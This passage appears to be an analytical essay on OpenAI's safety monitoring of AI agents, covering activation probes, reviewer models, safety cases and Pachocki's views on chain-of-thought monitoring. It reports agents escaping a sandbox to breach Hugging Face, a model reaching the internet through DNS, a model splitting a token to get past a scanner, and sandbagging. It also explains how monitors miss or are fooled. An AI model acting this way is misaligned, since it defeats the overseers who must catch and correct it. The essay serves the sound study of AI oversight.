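To train the probe, researchers label each token 1 if it comes from the bad behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For each token, they add a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)*a* to the probe's weights *w*, where *y* is the label, *p* is the probe's score and *a* is the token's activations. A bad token that scored 0.12 moves the weights a long way towards its activations, while one that scored 0.99 hardly moves them. The labels are a weak point. If an agent uses 300 of its 50,000 tokens to steal a password and researchers label the whole run as theft, the probe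 will learn mostly from ordinary work mislabelled as theft.

Such a detector takes very little compute. A probe on 10,000 activations needs 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 100 billion, ten million times as many. If OpenAI's classifiers are similar, almost all of the 20% goes to the investigators, and the classifiers help keep the total from being higher.

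Even a very low false-alarm rate per token produces many false alarms when a classifier checks billions of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier raises a false alarm on one harmless token in a million, and that a company monitors 100,000 runs a day of 50,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total. If the alarms are independent, a harmless run has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰) of setting off at least one, so the classifier flags around 4,900 harmless runs a day. If ten runs a day involve real misbehaviour and the classifier catches nine of them, fewer than one flagged run in 500 is a real case.

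A company can't page three teams 4,900 times a day. An investigator that cleared 99.9% of the harmless runs and kept eight of the nine harmful ones would leave about 13 alerts, most of them genuine. That reduction is the reason for having stages. A company would also tolerate many false alarms from the classifier because an investigator can discard a harmless run but can't recover a harmful one that it never receives.

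Real false alarms would probably cluster, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so they would affect fewer runs than in the example. A company could also require a high average score over a stretch of tokens, which would remove isolated false alarms but might miss a short destructive act. For example, one of OpenAI's long-running models issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command, which timed out, was only a few tokens long.

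### The follow-up in October

OpenAI published the additional details it had promised on 29 October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a first layer of "activation probes", followed by reviewer models that examine reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then review a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

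OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The system also caught a live case in September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. It flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI also used simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

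The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI built the system after studying the Hugging Face attack and could have tuned it to that attack without meaning to. Neither result is much evidence about activation classifiers, however, because traffic from OpenAI's most advanced training runs reportedly goes straight to a reviewer model. The September model was in training, so a reviewer may well have caught it without a classifier.

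This is hard to reconcile with the August description, in which the classifiers came first. OpenAI may have changed the design in the meantime, or the August post may have simplified it. Either way, the bypass makes sense. A reviewer that reads everything uses much more compute than a probe, but it doesn't depend on a probe to flag the problem first, and OpenAI apparently thinks that is worth the extra compute where a miss would be most dangerous.

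### What a high score leaves open

In its post on the path to Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had also added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse by customers. To catch a user who wants a working attack, a classifier may need to recognise little more than the conversation's topic. Catching a misaligned agent is harder, because the classifier has to distinguish an agent that is breaking into a server from one that has permission to test the server's defences, and both may issue the same commands.

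A probe trained on break-ins and ordinary office work could get a perfect score just by detecting whether a run involves hacking. It would then flag every authorised security test. Researchers can check for this with matched pairs of runs that differ only in whether the agent has permission. A probe that gives both runs 0.9 is detecting the topic, while one that gives 0.9 without permission and 0.2 with it is responding to something closer to the violation.

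Even this better probe would not show why the agent broke the rule. The agent might have misread its permissions, put finishing the task ahead of the rule, or lost track of the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and after it trained its long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. That training would do little to stop an agent that remembered the rule and broke it deliberately, but the probe could give that agent the same score as one that forgot.

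An investigator can sometimes find out why a model took an action that a classifier flagged. A security scanner once blocked an access token that the same model was trying to use. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Each step might have looked acceptable alone. A classifier could in principle have flagged the split, and an investigator would then have found the explanation in the model's reasoning, where it had written that it was trying to get around the scanner. If the model had written nothing, OpenAI would have had only a score and a list of actions, and would have had to guess why the model split the token.

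### Is it interpretability?

Activation classifiers can reasonably be counted as interpretability, although OpenAI puts them under chain-of-thought monitoring. Like sparse autoencoders, they treat concepts as directions in a model's activations. The main difference is that researchers choose the concept beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* lists linear probes among the field's methods, but calls them the "dumbest possible technique". Simple methods have often matched or beaten sparse autoencoders in practical work, so a definition of interpretability that excludes probes would omit some of the most useful results of looking inside models.

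A classifier's score can also conflict with what a model writes. Suppose an agent justifies an edit by writing that a failing test is outdated, but a well-tested classifier for deceptive edits scores the edit at 0.95. That score is evidence about the agent's reasons that no one could get from the transcript.

On the other side, a classifier's score doesn't identify any step in the model's computation. A blood test that screens for a disease also measures something inside the body, but after a positive result a doctor still has to find out what is wrong. Researchers could train an equally good classifier for a behaviour they didn't understand at all, provided they could label it. OpenAI's heading also makes sense because this system uses the classifiers to select what the investigators should read.

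The second view seems stronger, but an experiment could change that. If reducing activations along *w* stopped an agent from breaking into a server without affecting its authorised work, the classifier would be detecting part of the cause. The August post doesn't describe such a test, and OpenAI doesn't need one to decide whether to pause a run.

### Auditing Astra

Monitoring takes place while a model is working, whereas auditors try to find a model's hidden problems before anyone relies on it. Auditing is closer to the use of interpretability proposed in the 2023 plan. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before it uses an Astra model internally, and can block a model that fails. It also restricts each model's deployment for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent.

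Much of the alignment evidence OpenAI published for Astra concerns behaviour. For example, OpenAI built honeypots (tempting fake targets) from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to get at the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it would be weak evidence of alignment in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

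Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's system card to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also rewrote a section on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. In the new text, OpenAI stresses that it measures only the metagaming that appears in the chain of thought. Because Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's, a fall in that measure could mean that Astra thinks about its graders less often, or only that it writes about them less often.

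The OpenAI safety overview similarly reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI is investigating activation-based auditing, which could help detect this.

One such method might be a classifier that detects when a model recognises it is being tested. Researchers could train it on activations from obvious tests and from obviously real work, then run it on the alignment evaluations. If it often scored high when the model had written nothing about being tested, the model's good behaviour in those evaluations would be weaker evidence of alignment. Choosing the training data would be difficult because tests tend to be shorter and tidier than real work, and the classifier might learn to detect those differences instead. OpenAI hasn't committed to this or any other particular method.

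### Pachocki's diminishing bet

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI has to rely on such checks. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from its training to new situations, and he thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considers the ability to validate alignment by experiment "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves".

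He gives examples of how alignment training can go wrong. Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly outside their task. The alternative is to build on the decent characters a model has already learned from human text. Further training on very hard goals can undermine this, because the model may learn to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. A monitor reading the transcript of a harmful act would then find sincere-looking reasons and no admission of bad intent.

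Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for validation. This doesn't conflict with the company's reliance on alignment to prevent misbehaviour, since monitoring is meant to show whether the prevention works. He also wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this bet is shrinking, and gave three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
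- Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning.

He does not suggest that reverse engineering will make up for the loss. He compares it to neuroscience, in which researchers discover how small mechanisms work but can't describe how the whole works in a way that people can fully understand. His view is much less hopeful than the sparse-circuits announcement ten months earlier, although it concerns what researchers can do now and doesn't rule out later success.

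Pachocki sees "great value in combining ideas from CoT and activation monitoring", by which he means training monitors on a larger scale and giving them direct access to the network's internals. His example is confessions, a technique in which OpenAI trains a model to report honestly on its own misbehaviour. Confessions are attractive because the same network produces both the misbehaviour and the report, so training can teach it to draw on information that never appears in the transcript. Jan Leike made much the same argument for his discriminators in 2023.

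But OpenAI can reward a confession for honesty only where it already knows what the model did. Elsewhere it has to hope that the honesty carries over, even though monitoring was supposed to check whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Tests with planted misbehaviour could show how often confessions fail, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour researchers think to plant.

Such a monitor would use the model's internals without explaining them to people. OpenAI is researching the idea but had not based a safety claim on it by the time of the essay. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

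### What a safety case has to contain

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases come from industries in which accidents can kill people. OpenAI wrote in its September guidelines that the documentation it wants before a frontier training run continues should ideally amount to a safety case. This moves the safety argument from a model's release to its training.

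OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Interpretability could help by showing developers why a model behaves as it does, which would give them a better basis than test results alone for predicting how a more capable model will behave. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a part fails through metal fatigue can estimate how a larger version will fail.

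The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. They apply to reinforcement learning, and not to later use inside or outside the company. As The Indian Express reports them, the main technical requirements are these:

- Alignment training: clean the training tasks, using both AI agents and manual review, so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress.
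- Containment: invest heavily in sandboxes and the systems around them, and repeatedly attack them using models from the training run itself.
- Monitoring: run a live system that misses few misaligned actions. It should alert someone on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm.

Developers should also store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust the records after an incident.

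Together, these requirements suggest roughly this argument: the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm because of how the company trained it; if it does attempt it, it is unlikely to get out of its sandbox; and if it gets out, the company will notice and stop it in time. Each claim after the first is there in case the previous one is wrong. None of them refers to an explanation of the model's internal computations, so a developer could satisfy the reported guidelines without doing any mechanistic interpretability.

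### Where the argument still needs to look inside

The threshold for test recognition is a partial exception, because recognition happens inside the model. Suppose a company blocks any model that recognises more than 10% of its tests. If the company counted only what the model wrote, a model that recognised 40% but mentioned it in only 5% would pass. The company would have to either keep the model's written reasoning informative or measure recognition another way, most obviously from activations. The requirement would have little effect without a method that works, though the guidelines as reported don't prescribe one.

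The guidelines also keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. Activation classifiers need similar protection. Pausing a run after an alert doesn't teach the model anything, but deleting the flagged attempts and training on the rest might. If 100 of 1,000 attempts involve cheating and a classifier catches 90 of them, the ten it missed stay in the training data. If those ten earn high rewards, the model will learn to cheat in ways the classifier misses, even though no grader used the classifier's score. The Indian Express account includes no rule about deleting flagged attempts and training on the rest.

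The safety argument is hard to make without monitoring. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now believes frontier training should run without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out. It still relies on monitoring in case these measures fail.

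Activation classifiers are easier to replace than monitoring as a whole. Without them, a company could have reviewer models read everything, at higher cost, and still claim that staff will notice a problem in time. Losing readable reasoning would weaken the safety case more. In OpenAI's 2025 coding experiment, the monitor missed far more cheating when it saw only actions, so a company that had promised to miss very little could not keep that promise without the reasoning, at least for misbehaviour that subtle.

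By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, so they seem to have become more than an aspiration in less than two months. Pachocki wants commitments of this kind to become mandatory standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case, so outsiders can't check how much the company relies on the model's written reasoning, or whether it has used evidence from activations to justify continuing a run.
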